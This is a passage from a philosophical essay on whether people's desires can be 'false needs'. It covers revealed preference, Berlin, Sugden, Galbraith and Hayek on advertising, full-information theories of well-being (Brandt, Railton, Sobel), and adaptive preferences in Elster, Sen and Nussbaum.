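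The violation doesn't prove that Lena made a mistake. She may have slept badly in the second week and needed the coffee, or she may not care which bundle she gets. Consistency doesn't prove much either, because she would satisfy the axiom half the time if she tossed a coin each week. A long run of consistent choices would be better evidence that some ranking fits her behaviour, but it wouldn't show why she ranks things that way. She might like sandwiches, or she might give them to a colleague who can't afford lunch.

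The economist Amartya Sen has criticized the theory on this point since the 1970s. People sometimes act from what he calls commitment, choosing what they think is right although they expect to be worse off. Their choices then don't reveal what is best for them. Sen also argues that we can't tell whether choices are consistent without knowing the person's reasons. In one of his examples, a polite guest leaves the last apple in the basket but would have taken it if there had been another. The guest seems to reverse his preference between an apple and nothing, but he is consistently following the rule of not taking the last one.

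Beliefs create the same problem as motives. Hume's fruit-lover could choose the disagreeable fruit every day for a week, and his choices would be consistent until he tasted it. The record of his choices doesn't show that he thinks the fruit is delicious, let alone that he is wrong. Because someone who is consistently deceived satisfies the weak axiom, the axiom gives no support to the view, which Leiter rejects, that a person's interests are just the desires her choices reveal.

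### The danger of a "real self"

Berlin's argument is about what happens when people claim to speak for someone else's true self. He distinguishes negative freedom, which a person has to the extent that others don't interfere with her, from positive freedom, which is being her own master. He thinks the idea of positive freedom is harmless at first but can turn into a defence of tyranny.

A man who has stopped drinking may feel that his reason has brought his impulses under control. He starts to think of his reason as his real self and of his impulses as something lower. Theorists then identify the real self with something larger than the man, such as his class, his church or his nation. A ruler who forces him to obey can then say that his real self wanted to obey all along and that nobody has coerced him, even if he is struggling desperately.

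Berlin concedes to paternalists that it is possible, and at times justifiable, to coerce people for the sake of a goal, such as public health, that they would pursue themselves if they were more enlightened. He also grants that coercion may benefit the person who is coerced. But he calls it a "monstrous impersonation" to equate what a man would choose if he were different with what he actually chooses.

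A government that makes a driver wear a seat belt he hates can tell him that it is overriding his wishes in order to keep him alive, and he can argue about whether that is a good enough reason. If it instead tells him that deep down he wants to wear the belt, his objections stop counting as evidence of what he wants. The government also no longer has to justify coercing him, because it denies that it has done so.

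Berlin's argument is a strong objection to saying that people don't "really" want something when the only evidence is that they ought not to want it. It doesn't apply to the claim that the thing is bad for them, which Berlin treats as quite different. Gilabert can therefore accept the whole argument and keep his objectivism. The argument is a bigger problem for Marcuse, because he dismisses people's present answers as not their own. MacIntyre's complaint about a liberating elite is close to Berlin's.

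Many people talk about real selves without coercing anyone. A friend who says "you don't really want to phone her" usually just hopes you will put the phone down. Berlin is concerned with how rulers have used the idea. He calls the philosopher T. H. Green a genuine liberal, but says that many a tyrant could use Green's definition of true freedom to justify terrible oppression. So the danger depends on how much power the speaker has. Berlin also admits that a ruler could misuse negative freedom in the same way, by claiming to protect the "real" man from interference. Both abuses depend on dividing the person in two, which a critic of false needs can refuse to do.

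### Valuing the opportunity to choose

The economist Robert Sugden defends people's choices without assuming that people have stable preferences for those choices to reveal. *The community of advantage* (2019) summarizes his book of the same name. He wrote the book against other behavioural economists, who study how real decisions differ from those of a perfectly rational person.

Many of these economists think people have true preferences but make mistakes that stop them from acting on them. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, for example, say that people make decisions they would change if they had complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and no lack of willpower. On this view, policymakers should work out what people would choose without such errors and steer them towards it. Sugden says this pictures a person as an "inner rational agent" inside a faulty psychological shell. He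 sees no good evidence for the inner agent and thinks true preferences may not exist.

A man orders soup when the menu lists soup first, and salad when it lists salad first. An economist who wants to satisfy the man's true preference has to find out which dish he would choose if their position on the menu had no effect on him. But the man must read the dishes in some order, and there may be no fact about what he would choose without that influence. Experiments on unstable preferences, such as the one using Lichtenstein and Slovic's two bets, suggest that such cases are not rare.

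Sugden would keep people's options open. His Individual Opportunity Criterion is that more opportunity is better than less from each person's own point of view. Opportunity includes the chance to change one's mind, so a person can value it without believing that her preferences are coherent. In *Opportunity and Preference Learning*, Sugden adds that producers have an interest in supplying whatever people will pay for, whether the buyers have good reasons, bad reasons or none. He regards this as a reason to value competitive markets.

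Sugden also thinks economists speak to the wrong people. They usually write as if advising a benevolent ruler about what would be good for everyone else. He follows James Buchanan in addressing citizens one by one and recommending only what each can accept as in her own interest as she sees it. In his view, if you think someone is about to choose badly, you should talk to her rather than to a guardian who could stop her.

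Some people want fewer opportunities. A woman who is giving up smoking may ask her husband to hide the cigarettes, and it would be odd to tell her she is better off with them on the table. Sugden doubts that such wishes for self-constraint matter very much to policy. Even if they are uncommon, they are a problem for a principle that each citizen is supposed to accept. People's opportunities in a market also depend on their income, and someone with no money has few. Sugden partly accepts this, since he thinks everyone must be able to expect a share of the benefits, which typically requires some form of social insurance.

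*Taking psychology seriously*, a reply to Sugden from the perspective of self-determination theory, calls his criterion a step in the right direction but says it doesn't make enough use of what psychologists know. Answering his critics, Sugden maintains that a contractarian like himself puts opportunity before welfare, and before particular parts of well-being such as health. Godden, reviewing the book, points to its statement that each person is the ultimate authority on his own interests. Sugden's theory relies heavily on this statement, but it doesn't follow from his psychology. If people have no true preferences, their choices can't reveal any, and the man with the menu has no more authority than the economist on what he truly prefers.

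So Sugden can show that the critic who appeals to hidden true preferences may be looking for something that doesn't exist. An objectivist needs a different answer, because she never claimed to have found such preferences. Sugden could tell her to take her theory of well-being to the person concerned, which seems the right way to treat an adult. But even if she should only talk to him, he could still be mistaken about what is good for him.

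### Do wants count less if producers create them?

All of these arguments assume that the person choosing is in some sense the source of her choices. In *The Dependence Effect*, Galbraith (1958) questions this assumption. The title refers to how wants come to depend on the process that satisfies them. One man's new car makes his neighbour want one, and advertisers exist to create new desires.

Galbraith imagines a man whom demons attack every morning, filling him with a passion for silk shirts one day and for chamber pots or orange squash the next. If the demons simply arrive, we should applaud anyone who makes him a shirt. But if he is raising the demons himself, and each purchase stirs them up further, he might do better with fewer demons. Galbraith argues that we likewise can't defend production as satisfying wants if it also creates them. He thinks wants that advertisers have to create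 are not very urgent, because a hungry man never has to be told that he needs food. He later goes further and says that goods have zero urgency if there would be no demand for them without contrivance.

Hayek (1961), in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"*, agrees that people learn most of their wants from others. The innate ones are probably limited to food, shelter and sex. But he denies that learned wants are unimportant, because if they were, nearly all culture would be unimportant too. For example, nobody wanted to read Jane Austen's novels before there were novels. Schools deliberately give children a taste for literature, and even employ writers to do it. Hayek asks whether this makes poetry worthless to the pupils who come to love it.

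He seems clearly right that a learned want can still be important. Galbraith's own example of a humanitarian who keeps collecting money for hospital beds, and refuses to notice that the town doctor is knocking down pedestrians to fill them, supports him. The injured pedestrians urgently need care, even though the doctor caused that need.

But the example also contains a better argument than the one Hayek attacks. We can't count every hospital bed filled as a gain for the town, because the town would have been better off without the accidents. Likewise, if a firm creates a want and then satisfies it, we have to compare having both the want and the product with having neither. Someone who learns to love novels is probably better off than if she had never heard of them, but someone who learns to be ashamed of her four-year-old car and then buys a new one may be no better off than before she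 felt ashamed. Galbraith's more careful conclusion is that welfare at a higher level of production "may be the same", and Hayek's examples don't refute that. To make the comparison, though, we need a view of what makes a life go better, and knowing where the want came from doesn't give us one.

Hayek's second reply disputes the claim that producers "create" wants. He argues that producers influence what people want, but no single producer determines it, because each competes with the others and with the example of friends and neighbours. He says that if a producer could determine what consumers want, Galbraith's conclusions would have some validity. So the validity of those conclusions depends partly on how well advertising works.

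### How strongly advertising moves people

Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman (2021), in *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability*, measured how television advertising affected sales of 288 established American brands of packaged goods, such as soft drinks. They matched sales in 12,671 stores between 2010 and 2014 with data on how many households saw each brand's advertisements.

Firms advertise more where and when they expect to sell more, so a simple comparison would exaggerate the effect of advertising. The economists adjusted for lasting differences between stores, seasonal patterns and national changes in demand. The remaining differences in when and where ads ran came largely from how television stations sell their slots and had little to do with local demand. As a check, the economists compared counties on either side of television market borders and got almost the same results.

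For the median brand, the elasticity of sales with respect to advertising was 0.014, counting both immediate and later sales, so doubling a brand's advertising would raise its sales by about 1 percent. The mean was 0.023. Two thirds of the estimates were not statistically distinguishable from zero, and 7 percent were significantly negative. Price affected sales far more, with a median elasticity of about −1.6. For more than 80 percent of brands, advertising in a typical week cost more than it earned.

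Galbraith thought advertising budgets were too large for economists to ignore, and took them as a sign of how much effort goes into creating wants. Shapiro and colleagues' results suggest that a large budget is poor evidence of a large effect. They think managers may overestimate what their campaigns achieve, or have reason to fear for their careers if they admit that a campaign lost money.

This counts against the view that advertisers dictate what people want, but it doesn't settle the matter. The economists say their results may not apply to new products, which especially interested Galbraith. Because they studied single brands, their results don't rule out that people ignore each soft drink brand's advertisements but have learned from all of them together that a soft drink goes with a meal. The method also filters out national changes, so it would miss it if decades of advertising had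 gradually made the whole country more acquisitive.

Michel, Sovinsky and colleagues (2019), in *Advertising as a Major Source of Human Dissatisfaction*, looked for an effect of advertising on the life satisfaction of whole countries. They combined annual advertising spending in 27 European countries with surveys from 1980 to 2011, in which just over 900,000 people rated their life satisfaction on a four-point scale. They controlled for people's age, education, marriage and employment, national income and unemployment, and fixed differences between countries and years.

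Life satisfaction tended to fall in the years after advertising rose. The coefficient on the logarithm of the previous three years' advertising was −0.097, with a standard error of 0.036. Because the variable is a logarithm, doubling advertising corresponds to a drop of about 0.07 points, rather than the 0.09 points, or about 3 percent, that the economists report. A drop of 0.07 points is about two fifths of the difference associated with being married, and a bit less than a fifth of the difference associated with being unemployed.

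Michel and colleagues say their results can't be read as strictly causal. The number of people surveyed makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because the study uses one national advertising figure for everyone in a country in a given year. Something else that changed within countries might explain both trends, although they found no sign that falling satisfaction led to more advertising. When they separated the types of advertising, only newspaper and magazine advertising had large and significant negative effects. This is surprising if advertising works by showing people lives they can't afford, since television does that at least as vividly. They also didn't measure what people wanted, so the idea that advertising makes people unhappy by giving them endless desires remains a guess.

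The two studies are compatible. A man can see a hundred car advertisements, buy none of the cars and like his own a little less. If that happens often, Galbraith was right to worry about advertising, although the problem would be that it makes people discontented rather than obedient. We can't tell from either study which of a person's wants are false.

### The verdict on the overtime case

On this view, nobody else may overrule the woman's decision to keep working overtime and buying new cars. The mechanic was right to show her the true repair figures, since Mill allows advice and Sugden would want it addressed to her. Once she knows them, she can compare the car with the evenings better than anyone else. It doesn't matter much if she got the idea of a three-year cycle from a dealer, because she got most of her other ideas from someone too. The advertising studies don't help decide how far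 the dealer influenced her, since neither measured demand for cars.

Her past choices are weaker evidence of what she wants than they seem, because she was wrong about the repairs when she took those shifts. She never knowingly turned down the chance to keep the old car cheaply. Her choices since she was corrected are better evidence, if she can refuse a shift without losing her place on the rota. If she can't, she has been choosing between overtime and a worse job, and an observer who assumes she was free to go home will misread her choices.

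Her remark on the quiet evening creates a difficulty for this position, because she has given two answers. Berlin would object if somebody announced that her real self had spoken that evening and banned her from working overtime in its name. He could still consider a limit on working hours, as long as its supporters admitted that it would override what she chooses. Sugden would want her to be able to take or refuse the next shift and to change her mind the week after, and he wouldn't try to find out which answer was the true one. If she keeps taking the shifts, economists who go by revealed preference would conclude that she prefers them, whatever she said that evening.

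## What people would want if fully informed

Some philosophers hold that a desire is mistaken if the person would drop it under better conditions for thinking, for instance if she knew more. This lets a critic call a desire mistaken by the person's own standard, without deferring to her choices or consulting a list of human goods. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, criticises these theories but finds the link they make between a person's good and her own motivations undeniably attractive. If a person's good had nothing to do with anything she cared about, it would be unclear why she should take an interest in it.

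Most people who defend this position are subjectivists about well-being. They disagree about what the better conditions are.

### Brandt's exposure to facts and logic

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), the American philosopher Richard Brandt asked which desires would survive exposure to facts and logic. To test a desire, a person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant information to mind, at a time when it could affect the desire. Brandt called this "cognitive psychotherapy", though it involves no therapist and no attempt at persuasion. He considered a desire irrational if this process would extinguish it.

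Suppose a man grew up hearing his parents sneer at manual work. At forty he loves carpentry but can't bear the thought of doing it for a living. He may have no false beliefs about carpenters for a critic to correct. Brandt would have him repeatedly picture how the carpenters he knows spend their days and what they earn. This method suits wants and aversions formed by association, because a single correction may not remove them.

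It also means that an aversion can count as rational just because it is stubborn, though "rational" seems the wrong word for that. If a dog bit the man when he was three, he may go on hating dogs no matter how often he pictures friendly ones.

Brandt limits the information to what is available to the person in their own time. According to *Against utilitarianism*, a forum essay by the writer Gwern, Loeb objects that this makes people's good depend implausibly on the science of their day. A smoker in 1900 could have reflected on every fact then established about tobacco and kept his craving, but smoking was still bad for him.

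### Railton's fully informed adviser

Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, removes that limit and asks a fully informed version of the person for advice. His example is Lonnie, a traveller in a foreign country who feels miserable, has an upset stomach and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk, which is hard to digest, would make him worse. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, who reasons without error and knows everything about Lonnie's body, character and circumstances. Lonnie-Plus knows that clear fluids would soon help Lonnie and how unpleasant he would find them.

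Railton asks what Lonnie-Plus would want to want if he were in Lonnie's place, and the answer is presumably clear fluids. Railton asks this, rather than what Lonnie-Plus would like to drink, because the two may want different things for themselves. Lonnie-Plus has no wish to learn more, since he already knows everything, but he might still want Lonnie to be curious.

On Railton's account, the fluids are good for Lonnie because of the facts behind the adviser's approval, such as Lonnie's dehydration and his ability to get used to new tastes, and not because of the approval itself. Railton compares this to radioactive decay. A physicist who knew all the relevant facts might judge that an event has a one in five chance of happening, but her judgment wouldn't be the reason it has that chance.

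The account can also help explain why some people fare better than others. Tad, another dehydrated traveller, wants clear fluids, drinks them and perks up, while Lonnie stays listless. Both men did what they wanted, so that can't explain why Tad did better. Railton's explanation is that Tad's wants matched his interests better than Lonnie's matched his.

But Lonnie is wrong only about the means to feeling better, and disputes about false needs are often about ends. *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (Zhuang 2025) describes a second miserable traveller, David, who wants to turn on the radio although only boring news is on. He doesn't know that there is a music festival near his apartment. If listening to music is good for David in itself, his adviser would send him to the festival just to hear the music.

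Zhuang asks how anyone could tell what the adviser would say, and finds a problem with each answer. If only the idealised David can know, the account relies on desires it doesn't explain and may be circular. If we infer the advice from David's present love of music, his good depends on his present state of mind, but Railton wanted a person's good to be more independent of that. If David would come to love music only once idealised, the actual David may feel nothing at the festival, and it is unclear why he should go.

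Railton has plausible replies. There can be a fact about what is good for David even if nobody knows it. Railton only asks that a person's good be independent of what they think it is, and he already counts Lonnie's tastes among the relevant facts. The adviser is also advising David as he is, so he will consider whether David would be bored. But Zhuang's example does show that the adviser needs concerns as well as information. He gets those concerns from David, so if David has learned to expect very little from life, his adviser may expect little on his behalf.

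### Frankfurt's second-order desires and Geuss's two tests

Railton's question is about what someone would want to want. Harry Frankfurt had already written about such second-order desires in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), but his subject was free will and he didn't use an ideal adviser. Frankfurt's unwilling addict wants a drug but also wants to stay off it, and he wants the desire to stay off it to win. When he takes the drug, he acts against that second-order desire. A willing addict has the same craving and is glad to have it.

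A critic can use this distinction without imagining anyone fully informed, because she can ask the addict which desire he wants to act on. But his answer may rest on a mistake. Someone who needs nine hours of sleep may hate wanting to stay in bed because he believes healthy adults need only six. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, mentions Michael Smith's argument that followers of Hume have no rationale for preferring a second-order desire to whichever desire is stronger. They could prefer the second-order desires a person would have if informed, which brings them back to something like Railton's view.

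Raymond Geuss also considers the circumstances in which people form their wants. Gilabert describes two tests from Geuss's *The Idea of a Critical Theory*. Under the perfect-knowledge test, your real interests are those you would form if you knew all the facts about your situation and knew what would satisfy you. Under the optimal-conditions test, they are those you would form in conditions of freedom, meaning without deprivation or coercion and with correct information. The two tests may give the same results if people can have perfect knowledge only when they are free and full freedom includes perfect knowledge. The second test also supplies the description of freedom that Marcuse needed to avoid arguing in a circle.

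One objection to the perfect-knowledge test is that some people might know everything and still form monstrous interests. Geuss thinks this objection brings in morality where it doesn't belong. Railton similarly says that some people may be made in such a way that they need rather unappetising things to flourish. We can call those things immoral or philistine, but it would be wishful thinking to assume they can't be good for anyone.

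Geuss answers the objection that the optimal-conditions test is too utopian to tell us anything about people as they are. He argues that people are often in an intermediate position, in which they are somewhat deprived, coerced or ignorant but can still see how things could be better. For example, a cleaner with two jobs can work out what she would do with a free Sunday without imagining a perfect society.

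### Can anyone compare all those lives?

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that full-information theories are unworkable, though he defended them much later. The adviser is supposed to know what each of the lives open to a person would be like, and it is hard to see how anyone could. In one of Sobel's examples, an adviser comparing all the first kisses a person might have would need to experience each of them as a first kiss, which is impossible after the first one.

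Gwern's essay sorts the advisers Sobel considers by how they learn about the lives a person could lead. One never lives them. Another lives them one after another and remembers them all. If he has been a fighter pilot before he becomes a village baker, the village may bore him in a way that it wouldn't bore someone who had never left. A third forgets each life before he starts the next, so the earlier lives can't spoil the later ones. But he may judge baking best while he is a baker and flying best while he is a pilot, and somebody then has to decide which judgment counts.

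Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, describes the ideal behind such theories as a "birds-eye point of view", from which a person would be informed about all her possible lives at once. She doubts that the judgments of a fully informed self would have authority over the actual person. Norlin's (1995) review of the article reports her argument that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. A self informed about all those lives might care about very different things from the actual person.

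Rosati also objects that the theory identifies people with their current motivations, even though their ideals may conflict with them. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that a person's ideals are among her motivations. For example, if a timid man wishes he were brave, his adviser can take that wish into account along with his fears. This reply seems right about ideals people already have, but it doesn't show that the adviser would still care about bravery after experiencing all those other lives.

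Other replies lower the standard. Stephen Campbell, whose thesis Gwern summarises, suggests comparing lives two at a time and accepting a ranking that is accurate but not perfectly precise. Anton Tupa doubts that the adviser has to take up a person's point of view to judge that person's life. One reader of Gwern's essay proposes that two lives are incomparable if some well-informed versions of a person would recommend one and some the other. Another reader imagines Alice, who spends her only day alive reading a good book, and Bob, who spends his being beaten up by angry baboons. We can see that Alice has the better life without a complete theory of how to compare lives.

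The standard can be even lower in disputes about false needs. To show that a woman's want for a new car is mistaken, a critic only has to compare two lives that differ mainly in the car and the hours the woman works to pay for it, not her present life with the one she would have had as a nun. Sobel's and Rosati's objections are much more damaging to a theory of how good a whole life is for someone than to a claim about a single want.

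### The same facts in a different order

Even a single want may depend on the order in which a person learns the facts. Railton builds up his adviser's knowledge through a series of small changes in belief, and says the method works if their order doesn't matter in the end. He admits that this is "a big 'if'".

Suppose Hana gets the chance to take over a bakery and has no feelings about it yet. She then learns that she would bake all the bread herself, which she would love, and that she would have to get up at half past three. On its own, the first fact would raise her desire to take it over by 6 points on some scale, and the second would lower it by 6. But people who are already keen on something tend to mind its drawbacks less, and people who have been put off tend to be less impressed by its attractions. So let us assume that a fact has only half its usual effect when it goes against the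 way she is already leaning.

| Stage | Bread first | Early start first |
|---|---|---|
| Before she knows either fact | 0 | 0 |
| After the first fact | +6 | −6 |
| After the second fact | +3 | −3 |
| After going through both again in the same order | +6 | −6 |

Hana ends up wanting the bakery if she hears about the bread first, but not if she hears about the early start first. She believes the same two truths in both cases. Going over the facts repeatedly, as Brandt proposes, makes the difference bigger, because each repetition leaves her more settled in whichever attitude she started with.

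The objection that an ideally rational person wouldn't be influenced by order would work if Hana were ignoring evidence, but she fully believes that she would have to get up at half past three. She minds it less because she is looking forward to the bread, and it is hard to say how much she ought to mind. Telling her both facts at once would avoid the problem here, but nobody can take in everything about a bakery, let alone a whole life, at once.

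Railton thinks people's desires generally become more similar as their beliefs do, so perhaps the differences would shrink if Hana learned a lot more. He also accepts that an adviser might find several sets of wants equally appealing, with no single best one. A defender could therefore say that a want is mistaken only if the person would drop it whatever order she learned the facts in. By that rule, Hana wouldn't be mistaken whether she wanted the bakery or not. Lonnie's want for milk would probably still be mistaken, since it is hard to think of an order in which he could learn about his dehydration and still want milk.

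### Why should informed wants count?

In "Why Idealize?" (2005), David Enoch asked what entitles subjectivists to correct people's wants. Subjectivists start from the idea that things are good for people because people want them, but they notice that people often want things that turn out badly. Sobel gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, although they are incompatible and the marriage would fail. Subjectivists turn to informed wants to get a better answer, but Enoch thinks they have no good reason to do so except that they already know which answer they want.

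Enoch compares wants to a watch. Changing a watch's flat battery makes sense because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If it did, the watch would be right even with a flat battery. Similarly, if a thing is good for someone because she wants it, it is unclear why her want would need correcting. If it does need correcting, that suggests the thing was good or bad for her whatever she wanted. Enoch makes an exception for subjectivists who admit that they are revising the ordinary idea of value, and Sobel points out that many subjectivists do admit this.

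Sobel's main reply is that there is an independent fact to get right, namely what the thing is like. To find out which ice cream someone likes best, you would clean her palate between flavours and vary their order, because toothpaste can spoil the first one. You can do this without any idea of which flavour she ought to like. In the same way, the woman wants the marriage as she imagines it. Sobel says her desire isn't genuinely for the marriage as it would actually be, and thinks this is what people mean when they say they didn't "really" want something.

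This is a fairly good defence of talking about what people really want, and it is less dangerous than the talk of real selves that worried Berlin. Sobel accepts that, in the ordinary sense, the woman does want to marry her sweetheart, so her parents couldn't use his account to claim that she has already agreed to break off the engagement.

However, the reply only justifies correcting ignorance about the thing wanted. Geuss's second test also removes deprivation and coercion. A prisoner may know exactly what an hour in the yard is like, so a subjectivist needs some further reason why his want for that hour should count for less than what he would want if he were free.

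Gilabert makes a related objection to Geuss. If someone would form an interest in something under good conditions, that may be evidence that it benefits her, but it doesn't explain why it does. As an objectivist, Gilabert would look for the explanation in the thing itself. He allows that Geuss may instead mean that forming the interest makes it real, but says that Geuss would then be a subjectivist and face that view's problems.

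Railton partly avoids the objection, because he says that facts such as Lonnie's dehydration make the fluids good for him, and that the adviser only responds to those facts. But there are thousands of facts about Lonnie, including the colour of his socks, and on Railton's account his dehydration matters to his good because an adviser who knew about it would want him to drink something. If Gilabert asks why the adviser would want that, Railton can answer that Lonnie wants to feel better or that being ill is bad for people, but the second answer sounds like objectivism.

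A critic of a particular want may not have to choose between these views. On either view, if a man would stop wanting something once he understood it, that is a reason to doubt that it is good for him. The views differ more when he would still want it. A subjectivist then has no further grounds for calling his want mistaken, but Gilabert might have some.

### Does this make false needs testable?

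Asking what people would want if fully informed makes some claims about their desires testable. Suppose a critic thinks that people want large houses far from town only because they haven't properly imagined the commute. She could take a few hundred people about to buy such houses and ask a random half to drive the route at eight in the morning for a week. If that half bought the houses as often as the others did, she would have been wrong about the commute. She could also ask the buyers how they felt a year later. Sobel describes Donald Hubin's proposal that when people are disappointed by getting what they thought they wanted, their disappointment is a sign that they never wanted it for its own sake.

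But nobody has ever been fully informed, so no experiment can show what people would want if they were. If the drivers still buy the houses, the critic can say that they needed to know something else, and if they don't, the builder can say that one more fact would have changed their minds back. The builder might be right, because learning more doesn't always bring what people want closer to what they would want if they knew everything. What someone wants after hearing only about a vaccine's side effects may be further from that than what they wanted when they had heard nothing.

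Informing people can also disturb what the critic is trying to measure. Railton points out that even asking people to reflect on their preferences tends to affect what they say, so we should be cautious about inferring their interests from their answers. After a week in traffic, some of the drivers might give up on the house because they are sick of the subject.

The critic can deal with some of this by saying in advance which fact she thinks people are missing and what they will do when they learn it. She can also give the facts to different people in different orders. A test could then refute her claim that people would lose a particular want after learning a particular fact, but no test could refute the broader claim that they would lose it if fully informed. Claims about what people would want under conditions of freedom can be made testable in the same way. No one can raise a whole population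 without deprivation or coercion, but researchers can compare what people want before and after they get a secure income.

Marcuse's contented man could therefore defend his desire for his car and his television. If he still wanted them after hearing the critic's facts and spending a year with enough money and no boss, the critic ought to be less confident that his needs were false. Marcuse might reply that a year is too short to undo a lifetime of manipulation. That may be true, but he would then have to say how long would be enough.

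### The verdict on the overtime case

The woman still wants a new car after being corrected about the repair bill. That is some evidence that her desire isn't mistaken, but she may not know other things that matter. Railton's adviser would know how soon she got used to her last new car, whether her current car is likely to leave her stranded, and what her children would do if she were home at six. Brandt would want her to think about all this vividly and more than once, including when she is about to sign up for another shift.

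Her answer on the quiet evening is weak evidence of what the adviser might say. She had more peace than usual but not much more information, and she may have been thinking about her children before anyone mentioned the car. Frankfurt would point out that she said only that she would rather have the hours, not that she wished she didn't want the car. She may be happy to want it.

To find out more, somebody could go through the facts with her, starting with the car one evening and the children another, at a time when she could turn down shifts without being punished. If she gave up the car both times, it would be fair to call her desire for it mistaken. If her answer depended on where the conversation started, neither answer would show that the other was a mistake. If she still asked for the Saturday shift both times, defenders of this position should conclude that, as far as anyone can tell,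 she wants the car and isn't making a mistake.

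## Desires shaped by deprivation and power

If hunger or fear has led someone to care about very little, even a fully informed adviser may ask for very little on her behalf. Some philosophers therefore look at how a want came about, and discount it if the person has it only because her options were poor. They call such a want an adaptive preference. On this view, a woman's contentment doesn't show that she has enough, because she may have stopped wanting more when she found she couldn't get it, or may never have wanted more.

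### The fox and the grapes

The social theorist Jon Elster introduced the term and took his main example from a fable. A hungry fox can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. In *Sour Grapes*, Elster (1983) uses the fable to criticize utilitarians who measure welfare by how far people get what they want. By their measure, the fox loses nothing by going without the grapes, since he doesn't want them. But he stopped wanting them because he couldn't have them, so his lack of desire can hardly justify keeping them from him.

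Wanting something out of reach is frustrating. As LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains, the fox escapes this frustration by unconsciously rejecting the grapes he wanted. Elster doesn't object to every change in what people want. A woman who has tried both city and country, and from then on prefers the country wherever she lives, has learned something. Elster also accepts what he calls character planning, in which people deliberately try to change their own wants. For example, a runner with ruined knees might take up swimming and train himself to enjoy it.

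Elster mentions several signs that help to tell these cases apart:

- Adaptive preferences tend to reverse when the options change, whereas what people learn from experience tends to last. Someone who prefers the city whenever she lives there, and the country whenever she lives there, is probably adapting.
- People who adapt usually think less of what they can't have. People who plan their characters usually think more of what they can have.
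- Adaptation tends to go further than it has to. A fox who could reach a few grapes on the lowest branch might turn those down as well.
- A drive to reduce frustration produces adaptation, whereas a planner acts on a second-order desire about what to want.
- If a person wants something, and is free both to have it and to go without it, necessity can't have shaped the want.

The last test, whether the person is free to do otherwise, is the easiest to apply, but it can only show that a desire wasn't shaped by a lack of options, not that it was. A prisoner who likes reading in his cell fails the test because he isn't free to do much else, but he may have loved reading since he was six.

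Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, argues that Elster never draws a clear line between adaptation and character planning. The difference can't be that adaptation is unconscious, because most desires, such as hunger, form unconsciously. Second-order desires don't distinguish the two either. In an example Colburn takes from Marilyn Friedman, a wife who grew up believing in obedience wishes she didn't mind washing the dishes, and unconsciously suppresses her reluctance. Her second-order desire has shaped her first-order one, but she is hardly deciding for herself what to want.

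Colburn proposes instead that an adaptive preference has an explanation that the person can't be aware of. The fox could hardly go on thinking the grapes sour if he knew he thought so only because they hung too high. The swimmer, however, can tell anyone who asks that his knees explain his preference. This suggests that a critic could tell a person why she thinks he wants something and see whether he still wants it. If he denies the explanation, though, she needs evidence for it other than his denial.

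Nussbaum's more basic objection, in *Women and Human Development*, is that adapting is often good. Children who want to fly like birds give up the idea, and are probably better off for it. Nussbaum herself wanted to be the best opera singer in the world, and a short man may have hoped to be a basketball star. Neither was free to succeed, and both adjusted without planning to, much as the fox did. But Elster is mainly worried about people like the subjects of feudal lords, who didn't aspire to political equality. Nussbaum thinks he can't distinguish them from the short man without a theory of which goods people have a right to. If she is right, we can't tell from a desire's history whether anything is wrong with it unless we also have a view about what the person has stopped wanting.

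### Sen and Nussbaum on getting used to deprivation

The economist Amartya Sen is concerned with people who may never have wanted the things they lack, because they have gone without them all their lives or because others told them that such things were not for them. One of his examples, which Nussbaum reports, is a survey conducted near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Great Bengal Famine. Among widowers, 45.6 percent called their health "ill" or "indifferent", compared with only 2.5 percent of widows, none of whom chose "indifferent". Yet widows were particularly deprived in health and nutrition. Sen concludes that someone who measures well-being by satisfaction will mistake quiet acceptance of deprivation for a good life.

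This is good evidence that people's answers can be a poor guide to their health. It is weaker evidence that the widows had come to want less, because they may have wanted to feel better but seen no point in telling an official. Nussbaum adds that the widowers may have been unusually discontented because they had lost the wives who used to look after them. The survey supports Sen only because we have some evidence of the widows' health besides their own answers and assume that being healthy is good for them.

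Nussbaum's own examples come from India. In the desert outside Mahabubnagar, in Andhra Pradesh, she talked with severely malnourished women whose village had no reliable clean water. Nussbaum reports that they had apparently felt no anger about this before a government consciousness-raising programme began there. They knew no other way of living, and did not consider themselves malnourished or their living conditions unhygienic. After the programme they protested to the local government and asked for clean water, electricity and a health visitor. They kept flies off their food and washed more often. When she asked what had changed most, they answered almost in chorus, "We are cleaner now."

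Nussbaum thinks the programme obviously helped the women, even though their discontent had gone up. If satisfaction measured how well they were doing, the programme would have harmed them. She instead judges their situation by a list of central capabilities, the things everyone should be able to do and be, such as living a life of normal length and being safe from violence. She therefore concludes that the women had lacked something important even when they were content.

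She still gives some weight to what people want. She calls the view that it is irrelevant "platonism" and thinks it too disdainful of people's experience. It matters to her that the women are pleased with the improvements and wouldn't choose to go back. But by Elster's first sign, a change that people wouldn't reverse looks more like learning than adaptation. The women may have learned that they were ill, that the water caused it, or that officials could do something about it. None of this shows that they had previously preferred dirty water.

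Jayamma, another of Nussbaum's examples, carried bricks at a kiln. The women there did heavier work than the men for less pay, and had no chance of promotion. Her husband spent his earnings on himself, while she supported the children and did all the housework. She didn't protest any of this. Nussbaum says Jayamma seemed to have no sense that she had rights or that anyone was wronging her.

### Khader's definition

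The philosopher Serene Khader builds the objective standard into her definition. According to a review of her book *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she calls a preference adaptive if it is inconsistent with basic flourishing, was formed in conditions that don't promote such flourishing, and is one that "we believe" the person might be persuaded to change by examining it and living in better conditions. The short man's preference isn't adaptive under this definition, because people can flourish without playing professional basketball. The definition also doesn't require anything unconscious or irrational, so a woman can form an adaptive preference by thinking clearly about a terrible situation.

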